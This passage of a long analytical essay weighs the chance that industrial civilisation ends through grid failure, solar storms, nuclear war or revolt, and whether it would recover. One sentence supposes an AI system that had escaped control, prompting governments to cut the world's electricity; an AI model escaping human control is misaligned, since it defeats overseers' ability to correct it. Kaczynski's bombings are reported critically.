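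The most worrying disasters are those that destroy large transformers. Manufacturers build many to order, and each one takes 12 to 24 months. A country that lost a few could buy replacements abroad, but if many countries lost hundreds at the same time, the factories that make transformers might have no electricity either.

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) built a model that links the grid to liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and tested it against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019. In their simulations, a cyberattack on the US grid seriously disrupts the food supply, but fair distribution might prevent famine. A longer blackout could be much worse, with widespread famine possible if recovery from an electromagnetic pulse takes a year. The Venezuelan blackouts were far shorter than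 that, so the test offers only limited support for the year-long scenario.

### How bad a solar storm could be

Solar storms are the best-studied natural cause, but researchers still disagree about whether they could cause more than a temporary disruption. Oughton and colleagues simulated a once-in-250-years storm in the United States. They calculated the electric field at ground level, the currents it would drive through more than 10,000 substations, and the chance that each transformer would overheat. They estimate that about 5.7 million people, less than 2% of the US population, would lose power, at a cost of $2.04 billion a day.

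They describe this as a lower bound because it leaves out voltage collapse and failures that spread through the grid. An earlier study by Oughton and others considered blackouts affecting between 8% and 66% of the population, with losses of up to $41.5 billion a day. That team chose the blackout sizes in advance, so the figures estimate what a large blackout would cost, not whether a storm would cause one.

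Grid operators can also reduce the damage if they have warning. They could switch a grid off before a solar storm arrives and restart it afterwards, according to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand global disasters. *Preparing for the Next Carrington* (2026) quotes an estimate that a once-in-a-century storm would cost the United Kingdom £15.9 billion without protective measures, but £0.9 billion with better forecasting and a sturdier grid.

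A solar storm would probably have to be much stronger than the Carrington event of 1859, which damaged telegraph lines, to cause a worldwide loss of industry. Denkenberger and colleagues cite evidence that two storms in the past 2,000 years were far stronger than that. Estimates of how often strong solar storms happen are inconsistent. One estimate is a 0.033% chance per year for a storm as strong as the Carrington event. Another is 0.1% per year for a solar flare twenty times as powerful, although the much larger event should be rarer. A third implies that storms like the Carrington event happen more than once a century.

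### The chance of a global loss of industry

Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether preparing for a loss of industry would do more good per dollar than AI safety research. The answer depends partly on the yearly chance of a global loss of industry, for which they used two sets of assumptions. Each range below runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one such disaster in a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

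| Model | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01% to 1% | 1% to 63% |
| Second | 0.05% to 0.15% | 5% to 14% |

The first model's estimates range from a disaster that almost certainly won't happen this century to one that probably will. The second model's range is narrower, but not because of better data. Anders Sandberg, one of the four researchers, supplied its inputs himself. The first model draws partly on a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. The audience judged how much a loss of industry would harm humanity's long-term future, not how likely it was. The yearly odds in both models are therefore the judgement of a very small number of people.

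Those people also had a reason to take the risk seriously. Denkenberger works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that plans for such catastrophes, and the paper recommends spending more on the same kind of planning. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, but they aren't measurements. The researchers say they know of no quantitative estimates for a global cyberattack or a pandemic that halts industry.

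History doesn't narrow the range much either. If the chance of a global loss of industry were 0.01% a year, a century without one would be almost certain. If it were 1% a year, there would still be a 37% chance of such a century. The lack of a collapse since electricity became common is therefore mild evidence for the lower figure. This reasoning also assumes that the danger was the same before nuclear weapons and computer-controlled grids existed.

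The two models' results differ less than their extremes suggest. The average chance over a century, taken across each model's whole distribution, is about 17% for the first and 9% for the second. These averages are useful for arithmetic, but they have all the weaknesses of the original guesses.

Smaller disasters are more likely. The average estimated chance of losing a tenth of the world's industry is 3% a year in the first model and 0.4% in the second. At a steady 3% a year, at least one such disaster would be almost certain within a century. But nine-tenths of the world's factories would still be running and could supply the affected region, so a high chance of a regional disaster doesn't make a return to pre-industrial life likely.

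### Forecasts of nuclear war

Of the disasters that could shut down industry, nuclear war has the most forecasts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
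| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

If the risk stayed constant, the experts' 5% would be about 0.24% a year, or 22% a century, and the superforecasters' 1% would be about 0.05% a year, or 5% a century. These figures are for a much smaller disaster than a global loss of industry, though they look similar to the estimates for one. Ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of humanity, and the Second World War killed roughly 80 million people without ending industrial society.

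Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament considered an event closer to a collapse. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median among twelve specialists was 8%. Even then, factories in countries far from the war might survive, so it would be a mistake to count the whole nuclear risk as a risk of a lasting return to pre-industrial conditions.

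Forecasters disagree even more about specific events. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the highest answer, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%. With probabilities this small, a good track record is little help in deciding which answer to trust.

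Formal models leave the risk uncertain. Denkenberger and colleagues cite one that put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia at an average of 1.7% a year. At that rate, the chance over the 21 years to 2045 is about 30%, six times the experts' median estimate for any nuclear disaster with more than 10 million deaths.

The experts also expected the risk to depend heavily on politics. The median expert thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. The median estimate was that six policies together, including a secure network for leaders to communicate in a crisis, would halve the risk.

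### Farming without industry

Whether a loss of industry led to mass starvation would depend largely on how much food farmers could grow without it. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated this for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres wide at the equator. For most cells they had data on yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then fitted an equation of this form for each crop:

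ln(average yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + terms for climate and soil

The *b*s measure how strongly each factor affects the yield. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. As an invented example, if losing machinery cuts a yield by 30% and losing fertiliser cuts it by 20%, losing both leaves 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the yield. Moersdorf and colleagues fitted the equations to 80% of the cells and checked them against the other 20%.

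The simulation of the disaster lowers farm inputs in two steps. In the first year, farmers can still run their tractors, because the world's stocks of petrol and diesel are almost three times what agriculture uses in a year. But electric and diesel irrigation pumps stop, and farmers have only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. After the first year, the stocks are gone, so cattle pull the ploughs and their manure is the only fertiliser.

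| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do best in the first year because they can take nitrogen from the air. Regions with the most industrialised farms lose the most. Once stocks run out, average yields fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania and by 44% in Europe and South America. In parts of Central Europe they could fall by 75%. The average loss over both phases is 32% in Asia and about 26% in Africa, where many farmers would lose less because they already use little fertiliser or machinery and harvest less as a result.

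The results are probably too optimistic. The equations compare places that have different inputs today, whereas a disaster would take inputs away from places that already rely on them. Farmers who have always worked with oxen have trained animals, suitable tools and seeds that grow well without much fertiliser, but a farmer in Iowa whose tractor has just run out of diesel may have none of these. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that they had to leave out seeds, crop varieties and farmers' knowledge, and that most of the missing factors would make the losses worse. Their equation for rice also implausibly predicts higher yields without pesticides. An earlier study, based on historical yields, estimated a fall of 60%.

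Even after a fall of that size, there might be enough food in total. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that pre-industrial yields, which they put at about 1.3 tonnes of dry crops per hectare, could feed everyone. A rough calculation narrowly supports this. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, so the harvest would be nearly 2 billion tonnes. At 4,000 kilocalories per kilogram, that would provide about a quarter more than 8.2 billion people need at 2,100 kilocalories a day. Farmers would have to save some of the harvest as seed, and rats and damp would spoil some. People would also have to eat crops that now go to livestock and biofuel.

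Moving the food is the harder problem. Much of the surplus grows in places like the American Midwest, thousands of kilometres from the cities that import it. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest fitting sails to ships, using animals to pull vehicles and moving people closer to farms. They also propose a shortwave radio network to tell people that there is a plan. This work would have to start quickly, because global food reserves would last only four to seven months. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) conclude that the food trade copes well with small shocks but is vulnerable to large ones. They were considering a world that still has a trading system.

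So the harvest would be large enough to feed everyone, but it is doubtful that everyone would get food. Strangers would have to share it across long distances while their governments, phones and lorries were failing. If they didn't manage this, cities could face famine while grain rotted in the countryside.

A disaster that killed crops but spared industry might be easier to survive. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) found that if every crop died at once, the United States could probably feed itself on edible bacteria grown on natural gas, using about 16% of its yearly gas production and 6% of its electricity. Even in September, when stocks are lowest, stored food and livestock would last 21 to 22 months with careful rationing, which might be just long enough to build the factories. In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and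 ruin harvests far from the fighting. Countries that still had electricity and working factories would have more ways to feed themselves.

### A race between replacement and collapse

A simple model can estimate the chance that machines replace people before industry collapses. It assumes that replacement and collapse each have a constant hazard rate, and that only the first to happen counts. If replacement has a 50% chance of happening within *T* years, its hazard rate is *r* = 0.693 / *T*. If collapse has a hazard rate of *c*, the chance that replacement comes first is *r* / (*r* + *c*).

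For a 50% date 21 years away, *r* is 3.3% a year. If the rate of collapse is 0.1% a year, replacement comes first in 3.3 / 3.4, or 97%, of cases. The table also includes a 50% date 90 years away, for which *r* is 0.77% a year. The two dates roughly match the surveyed AI researchers' answers of 2047 and 2116, but the numbers are meant as an illustration, not a forecast.

| 50% date for replacement | Replacement first, collapse at 0.1% a year | Replacement first, collapse at 1% a year |
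|---|---|---|
| 21 years away | 97% | 77% |
| 90 years away | 89% | 44% |

Collapse is more likely than replacement to come first only if full automation is far away and the risk of collapse is at the very top of the range from Denkenberger and colleagues. At their first model's average risk of 0.3% a year, replacement comes first in 92% of cases with the near date for full automation and 72% with the far one.

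The constant rates are unrealistic, since hardly anyone thinks full automation is as likely next year as in 2045, but this affects the results much less than the choice of dates and collapse rates does. With a 1% yearly risk of collapse, replacement that was certain to arrive after exactly 21 years would come before collapse 81% of the time, compared with 77% in the table. For exactly 90 years, the figure would be 40% instead of 44%.

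The model's omissions are bigger problems. The researchers' dates are for when automation becomes feasible, not for when machines actually replace people. The model also doesn't allow for a deliberate halt or a plateau. If machines never replaced most people, a constant risk of collapse would eventually make collapse certain, but at 0.1% a year that would take a thousand years on average. Collapse would permanently prevent replacement only if industry never returned.

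The model also treats the two risks as independent, although AI could affect both. *It's Time to Consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) lists AI with war, volcanoes and pandemics as a possible cause of a sudden shock to the food supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) warns that it is becoming much easier for governments to build AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. A mistake in such a system could start a war. But AI could also help people find weaknesses in a grid before attackers do, predict solar storms or develop vaccines faster.

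The table shows roughly how much these links could matter. Suppose that rapid progress in AI makes full automation likely within 21 years but also raises the risk of collapse from 0.1% to 1% a year. The chance that replacement comes first then falls from 97% to 77%. If AI instead reduced the risk from 1% to 0.1%, the chance would rise from 77% to 97%. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger.

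People might cause a collapse to prevent a machine takeover. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that governments might cut off the world's electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped control. The threat of a takeover would then have caused the collapse, so the two outcomes would not be competing risks.

Automation would also change which disasters were dangerous. A pandemic could hardly shut down a grid that ran without human workers, but a cyberattack on it might do more harm. Jehn and colleagues describe how Ukraine went back to controlling its grid by hand after Russian attacks disrupted the digital equipment. They note that this is less likely to work with a newer grid, and it also requires people who still know how to run the grid by hand.

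## Whether industry would come back after a collapse

A collapse would lead to lasting pre-industrial life only if some people survived it and their descendants never rebuilt industry. The most detailed estimates of both come from two studies by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. She thinks humanity would probably survive a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people, and she puts the chance that industry would eventually return at 97% or more, though it could take thousands of years.

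### How few survivors would be enough

Rodriguez's first study, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, considers three catastrophes.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
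| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and a more severe nuclear winter | "Fairly unlikely" |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. In principle, 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth.

Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million and the same odds for each, that chance rises to 92%, but she finds it implausible that a group of a million would be so likely to die out.

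As she acknowledges, this calculation depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others'. If there were a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a persistent disease, would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Her best evidence for independence is geographical. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia might cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern Hemisphere by only 5 to 10°C, so people could probably still farm in parts of Australia and New Zealand.

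Humanity could survive even if nearly everyone died. Rodriguez estimates that leftover supplies would last billions of people no more than about a year, but could last a much smaller population a decade. If a pandemic killed half of humanity and civilisation then collapsed, she would expect hunger and fighting to reduce the remaining four billion people to between 10 and 100 million. She calls her study a first step, and spent only one or two hours researching whether survivors would fight each other.

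### The odds that industry would return

In her second study, Rodriguez assumes that the survivors lose farming as well as industry. She asks whether both would arise again if history were rerun, whether conditions after a collapse would speed this up or slow it down, and how long it would take.

She is confident that farming would come back, because people in several regions invented it independently after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Industry is harder to judge because it arose only once, in Britain. It may not have been a fluke, since trade spread British methods before anyone else had time to invent them separately.

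Historians disagree about whether other societies came close to an industrial revolution. Rodriguez reports the view that the Roman Empire could have sustained something like one, but Bret Devereaux says in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022) that Rome was never close. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. It is unclear whether China was unlucky or lacked something that Britain had.

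With only one case to go on, Rodriguez guesses that industry takes 10,000 years on average to follow farming, with a 90% interval of 500 to 30,000 years. Her pessimistic version assumes that Britain was very lucky, and that industry would arise as early as it did in only one in ten reruns of history. This raises the average wait to 90,000 years.

She then estimates how much faster or slower a second attempt would be.

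| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Used-up resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

This shortens the expected wait to between 100 and 3,700 years, or between 1,000 and 33,000 years in the pessimistic version. Most of the improvement comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, but she calls her estimate of their effect very speculative. Without that estimate, the combined effect ranges from about 0.5 to 9 times, so the second attempt could take longer than the first.

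As with replacement and collapse, the probability of recovery depends on which comes first, in this case the return of industry or natural extinction. Rodriguez's range of 97% to 99.99% assumes an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. If industry takes an average of 30,000 years to return, the chance of recovery is 870,000 / (870,000 + 30,000), or 97%. She also shows that the chance falls to 32% for the same average wait if the extinction risk is 1 in 14,000 a year, roughly the highest that fits the survival record of *Homo sapiens* alone.

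This method also assumes that industry will return if humanity survives long enough. If there is a 10% chance that a lack of fuel or a hostile climate makes that impossible, the chance of recovery is at most 90%, however rare natural extinction is. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. By then she thought long stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

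The philosopher Toby Ord is similarly optimistic about recovery. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and unrecovered collapse, at about 1 in 1,000 in the next century. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity at 4%. If both estimates are right, only about one such war in forty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

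The philosopher William MacAskill also expects recovery, but worries that people will have burned the fuel they would need. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he gives this as a reason to leave fossil fuels in the ground.

These opinions are not independent, so their agreement is not much stronger evidence than a single estimate. MacAskill advised Rodriguez, and the extinction rates she used come from a paper that Ord co-wrote. She also drew on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who has written a review of research on collapse and recovery, and with Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who supervised her work. She and Dartnell both contributed to MacAskill's book.

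### What the survivors would inherit

Dartnell wrote *The Knowledge*, a popular guide to rebuilding civilisation from scratch. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that the metal people have mined would still be there after a collapse. A thousand years later, even a badly rusted skyscraper would be rich ore, and blacksmiths could work it with seventeenth-century methods.

Survivors could also copy or reuse old machines. According to Rodriguez, the first precise metal screw, which other machine tools depend on, took 200 to 300 years of improvements to make, but survivors could take one from an abandoned workshop. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Civilians in the Bosnian War made floating generators out of car alternators. Like them, survivors of a collapse would already know what they were trying to build.

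Books would help survivors remember. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Seed vaults preserve crop varieties.

But books may not be enough. Dartnell thinks ordinary libraries explain current engineering methods but leave out the simpler steps needed to reach them. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, and the toaster worked for thirty seconds, according to Long Now's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*.

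People have also lost skills when they could still see good examples of the work. Rodriguez mentions islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans who mostly stopped building in concrete after the fall of Rome, although the Pantheon was still standing. She argues that books make the modern case different. The Roman example weakens her argument more than she suggests, because the architect Vitruvius had written down how to make concrete and medieval monks copied his text.

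Small populations lose skills most easily. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a village has fewer exceptional pupils than a city. A collapse that left a few thousand scattered groups could therefore destroy more knowledge in the following century than in its first year.

### Industry without easy coal

Fuel is the most serious physical obstacle to recovery, because people have already extracted much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. *The organic economy* (Warde, 2024) explains that coal probably supplied more of Britain's fuel than wood and peat by the 1640s. People used coal because it was cheaper, not because Britain had run out of trees. A miner could supply more energy than a woodcutter, and coal was easier to transport per unit of energy.

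Dartnell's answer in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), as quoted by Long Now, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

Electricity would be the easier part. People have used windmills and waterwheels for centuries, and Dartnell suggests attaching generators to them. Making a generator takes only magnets, copper wire and some knowledge of electromagnetism. Electric trains and trams could then do much of the work that steam engines did in the nineteenth century.

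Factories can run their machines on water power instead of coal. In *From water to steam*, Andreas Malm argues that British cotton manufacturers switched to steam because it gave them more control over their workers, not because water power was scarce. Solar panels could only come later, because making the extremely pure silicon they need already requires advanced industry.

Heat is harder to replace, because makers of iron, cement, brick and glass need very high temperatures, and Dartnell thinks there are few good ways to reach them without burning something. Charcoal is the obvious substitute for coal. Ironmakers used it before coal, and Brazil still makes a large part of its steel with it, according to Dartnell. So charcoal works, at least with modern equipment, but how much industry it could support would depend on how much wood people could grow.

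*The Drake equation and fossil fuels* (2026), by Lincoln Taiz and colleagues, makes the strongest case that survivors couldn't grow enough fuel. They argue that any industrial civilisation, on Earth or elsewhere, needs large, accessible coal deposits. A forest supplies at most about 0.5 watts of wood energy per square metre, while pre-modern cities used 20 to 30, so a city needed a forest about fifty times its size. A coal mine supplies 1,000 to 10,000 watts per square metre.

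Taiz and colleagues call it geometrically impossible to supply large cities with wood from the surrounding land, but supplying towns would be manageable. A town of 10 square kilometres would need all the wood within about 13 kilometres, while a city as large as London would need the wood from more than half of England. Relying on wood would therefore clearly limit the size of cities, but it is less clear that it would rule out industry.

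A global estimate leads to a similar conclusion. If forests produce wood energy at 0.5 watts per square metre, a hectare yields about 158 gigajoules a year. Britain in the 1850s used about 110 gigajoules per person a year, the yield of about 0.7 hectares. If 800 million people survived, they could match that with about a seventh of today's forests. All the forests on Earth would not be enough for 8.2 billion people. In practice, people would need more forest than this estimate suggests, because making charcoal loses much of the wood's energy and many forests grow more slowly than assumed here.

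A collapse would therefore ease the shortage at first by reducing the population and letting trees grow back on abandoned farms. The shortage would return as the population grew and needed the land for food, much as it did in Britain. Dartnell thinks the best places for a second industrial revolution would be parts of Scandinavia or Canada, which have large forests and fast-flowing rivers.

Salvaged metal would reduce the need for charcoal, because melting scrap takes less energy than smelting ore. According to Taiz and colleagues, an electric furnace uses about 500 kilowatt-hours per ton of steel. Rodriguez describes a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. That would be enough electricity for about 100 tons of steel a year. But a large modern furnace draws roughly 20,000 times that windmill's average power,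 so survivors would need hydroelectric dams or much smaller furnaces.

All this assumes that easy coal is gone, which isn't true yet. Dartnell thinks oil would be hard to get, but says plenty of coal remains close enough to the surface for open-cast mining. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850.

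If industry collapsed this century, survivors near such deposits could probably start again with coal, while those elsewhere would have to trade for it or rely on wood. The outlook would be worse if people kept burning coal for another century or two before a collapse, or if industry fell and recovered several times. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources for one or a few recoveries, but is much less sure there are enough for many.

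### Earlier collapses

Many complex societies have collapsed, but none of them was industrial. Around 1200 BCE, at the end of the Late Bronze Age, fires destroyed many of the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, the Hittite Empire in Anatolia broke up, and trade across the eastern Mediterranean shrank. The Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries.

Roman rule in Britain ended around 410. Within a few decades most towns had emptied, new coins had stopped arriving, and potters had largely stopped using the wheel. The English began minting coins again in the seventh century, but large towns took much longer to return.

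The Black Death killed far more people but did much less damage to institutions. Rodriguez cites estimates that it killed 23% to 60% of Europeans in the fourteenth century. Farming, trade and government continued, although England's population probably didn't regain its earlier size until the seventeenth century. This is good evidence that a society can survive enormous loss of life. But most medieval Europeans already grew food by hand, while a modern city depends on specialists to run its power stations, water supply and transport.

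These recoveries are weak evidence about a global collapse because they relied on outsiders. The Greeks learned to write again by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived. When an English abbot wanted glass windows in the 670s, he sent to Gaul for glaziers. If industry failed everywhere, no industrial society would be left to help the others rebuild. An isolated region might keep its power stations running and could then provide that help, but in that case the collapse would not be fully global.

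History can also make us too pessimistic about recovery. Nobody in post-Roman Britain had a description of a steam engine or knew that germs cause disease, whereas survivors of an industrial collapse would know that aircraft and antibiotics were possible and could skip centuries of failed experiments. Past societies had to regain only a pre-industrial standard of living, so the speed of their recovery is weak evidence of how long it would take to rebuild a power grid.

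### A simulation that assumes recovery

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, running each one 200 times over 1,000 years. Each simulated society gains technology and uses up resources every year. It collapses if its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. After a delay that is fixed within each run but varies somewhat between runs, it gets back part of its original resources and starts again.

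Civilisation was active for between 38% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. In seven of the ten scenarios, it collapsed in every run. These percentages follow almost directly from numbers that Blanco and colleagues chose, so they are not forecasts. They say their values for the depth of collapse and for recovery are "not based on empirical observation".

The lowest result, from the scenario called Living with the Land, can easily be reproduced by hand. Society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is then inactive for 100 years and recovers 60 units, which last 24 years. Repeating this cycle of recovery and collapse gives 384 active years in 1,000, or 38%. In the scenarios called Golden Age and Out of Eden, society never collapses, because Blanco and colleagues set both resource depletion and the risk of disaster to zero.

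The simulation can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse without recovery is, because its resources always return after a delay. Blanco and colleagues find that the most important factors in most scenarios are how fast a society uses up resources and how much it gets back after a collapse. This helps explain the model, but in a real collapse the main uncertainty is whether people would get back enough resources to restart industry at all.

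### Replacement after a recovery

If industry returned after a collapse, machines could still go on to replace human workers, so even a high risk of collapse might only delay replacement. In the least favourable case of the simple race between replacement and collapse, with full automation 90 years away and a 1% yearly risk of collapse, replacement came first only 44% of the time. If industry returns after nine in ten collapses and the same odds apply each time, the chance that replacement eventually happens is 0.44 / (1 − 0.56 × 0.9), or 89%. In the other 11% of cases, industry collapses and never returns.

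Repeated collapses, as in Vinge's Wheel of Time, could lower these odds by using up fuel. If the chance of recovery is 90% after the first collapse, 50% after the second and zero after the third, replacement eventually happens in 72% of cases. Both calculations ignore the possibility of a plateau or a deliberate halt, so they overstate the chance of replacement.

Industry could also return without AI. A few hundred million people might be able to run electric railways and steelworks on charcoal and river power but not make advanced chips, which now depend on thousands of specialised suppliers and a world market. But people who had read about thinking machines would know they were possible, and might build them sooner after industrialising than their ancestors did. One reader of Rodriguez's study worried that a recovered society might have worse values than today's and build those values permanently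 into its AI.

How long recovery takes also matters. One reader thought people could rebuild industrial society in about 200 years, even from hunting and gathering, while the top of Rodriguez's main range is 3,700 years. At 25 years per generation, that is 8 generations versus about 150. A collapse with recovery after 3,700 years would not count as permanent, but everyone alive today and their descendants for millennia would live without industry.

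## Revolt, prohibition and slow decline

Industry could also end without a disaster. People might destroy their machines in a revolt, governments might ban them, or industrial society might shrink over several centuries. No industrial country has returned to pre-industrial life in any of these ways, so the evidence comes from fiction, failed or partial attempts, and simple models.

### Butler's war on the machines

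The writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the New Zealand newspaper The Press in June 1863, that machines were evolving much faster than animals. People in effect bred them by keeping and improving the useful designs. Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. People would probably live comfortably, since machines would need them for repairs and for making new machines, but they would no longer be in charge.

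He proposed that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against" machines of every kind, without exception. He added that if people found this impossible, they were already slaves. The letter is half a joke, but this last point is serious, because the longer people wait, the more they depend on the machines and the more they would lose by destroying them.

Butler imagined such a war in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Centuries before the story begins, a professor in an isolated country persuades his fellow citizens that machines will supplant them. The civil war that follows kills about half the population. The side opposed to machines wins, partly because it uses every modern weapon it can get and invents several more. The winners burn the engineering books and wreck the workshops. After much haggling, they agree to keep any machine in use for more than 271 years. In 2026 that rule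 would spare the steam pumps that drained British mines before 1755, but nothing that runs on electricity.

In the novel, the ban lasts because hardly anyone from outside reaches the country. Even so, scholars later dig up fragments of the old machines and work out what they were for. The scholars don't want to use the machines, but a less contented generation could.

### Kaczynski's case against reform

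Theodore Kaczynski made the best-known modern argument for ending industry. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted bombs that killed Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray and injured many others. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) gives the number of injured as 23, while the FBI gives it as 24. Newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto in 1995 because he threatened to kill more people if they refused.

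He argued that reform can't work because each new technology looks harmless or useful when it arrives. A car is at first an extra option for people who want one. Then planners build cities around cars, shops and jobs move out of walking distance, and people who would rather walk have to drive, though nobody voted for the whole change. He thought people couldn't keep the parts of technology they liked and drop the rest, because modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, electronics and a rich economy. Any group that held back on its own would lose to groups that didn't. He concluded that people had to end the entire system or accept either extinction or life as the machines' pets.

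He was right that technologies become hard to give up. In *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) describe a ratchet effect that makes digital technology difficult for individuals to abandon. For example, someone who gives up her smartphone may find that her bank assumes she has one.

The claim about inseparable parts is much weaker, because newer technologies mostly depend on older ones rather than the reverse. Makers of advanced chips need power stations, but engineers ran power stations for decades before anyone made an advanced chip. People can therefore often remove a recent technology without losing the older ones it depends on, at least until they rebuild the older ones to rely on it. Nearly all governments have already phased out the refrigerator gases that damaged the ozone layer, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped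 in 2021. Both products had substitutes, so Kaczynski could have replied that industry had only swapped one product for another. But airlines gave up supersonic passenger flights in 2003, mainly because of the cost, with nothing as fast to replace them, and the rest of aviation carried on.

Moen makes several further objections. Kaczynski counts the harms of technology and almost none of the benefits, although average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He accepts that a hunter can be stoic about disease, but doesn't allow that an office worker could be stoic about bureaucracy. He gives no evidence that extinction and domestication are the only possible futures for an industrial society, and elsewhere he insists that no society can predict its own development. His plan also requires revolutionaries to use advanced technology to win power and then give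 up both.

Kaczynski thought a revolution against technology would be irreversible because the tools would be gone. If Rodriguez's estimates of recovery are even roughly right, Kaczynski was probably wrong. To make the revolution permanent, people would also have to destroy the world's technical knowledge and keep their descendants from rediscovering it.

### Historical attempts to turn back

The Luddites were English textile workers who attacked machinery between 1811 and 1817. They started with knitting frames around Nottingham, then went on to shearing frames in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. Knitters had worked on frames for two centuries, and mostly objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods or cut pay. The Luddites were not trying to end industry. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the authorities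 hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Some employers raised wages or put machines away for a while, but the textile industry kept mechanising.

English farm labourers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. In *Captain Swing*, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé conclude that the machines didn't return on the old scale. While labour was cheap, many farmers gained little from the machines and could do without them. Farmers did mechanise later in the century, as labourers left for the towns.

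Japan is the most popular example of a country that gave up a technology. Japanese smiths were copying Portuguese muskets by the 1540s, and armies soon used them in large numbers. According to Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the Japanese then went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. A review of the book in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, *a giant step back* (1979), reports that Perrin saw this as proof that people can control technology.

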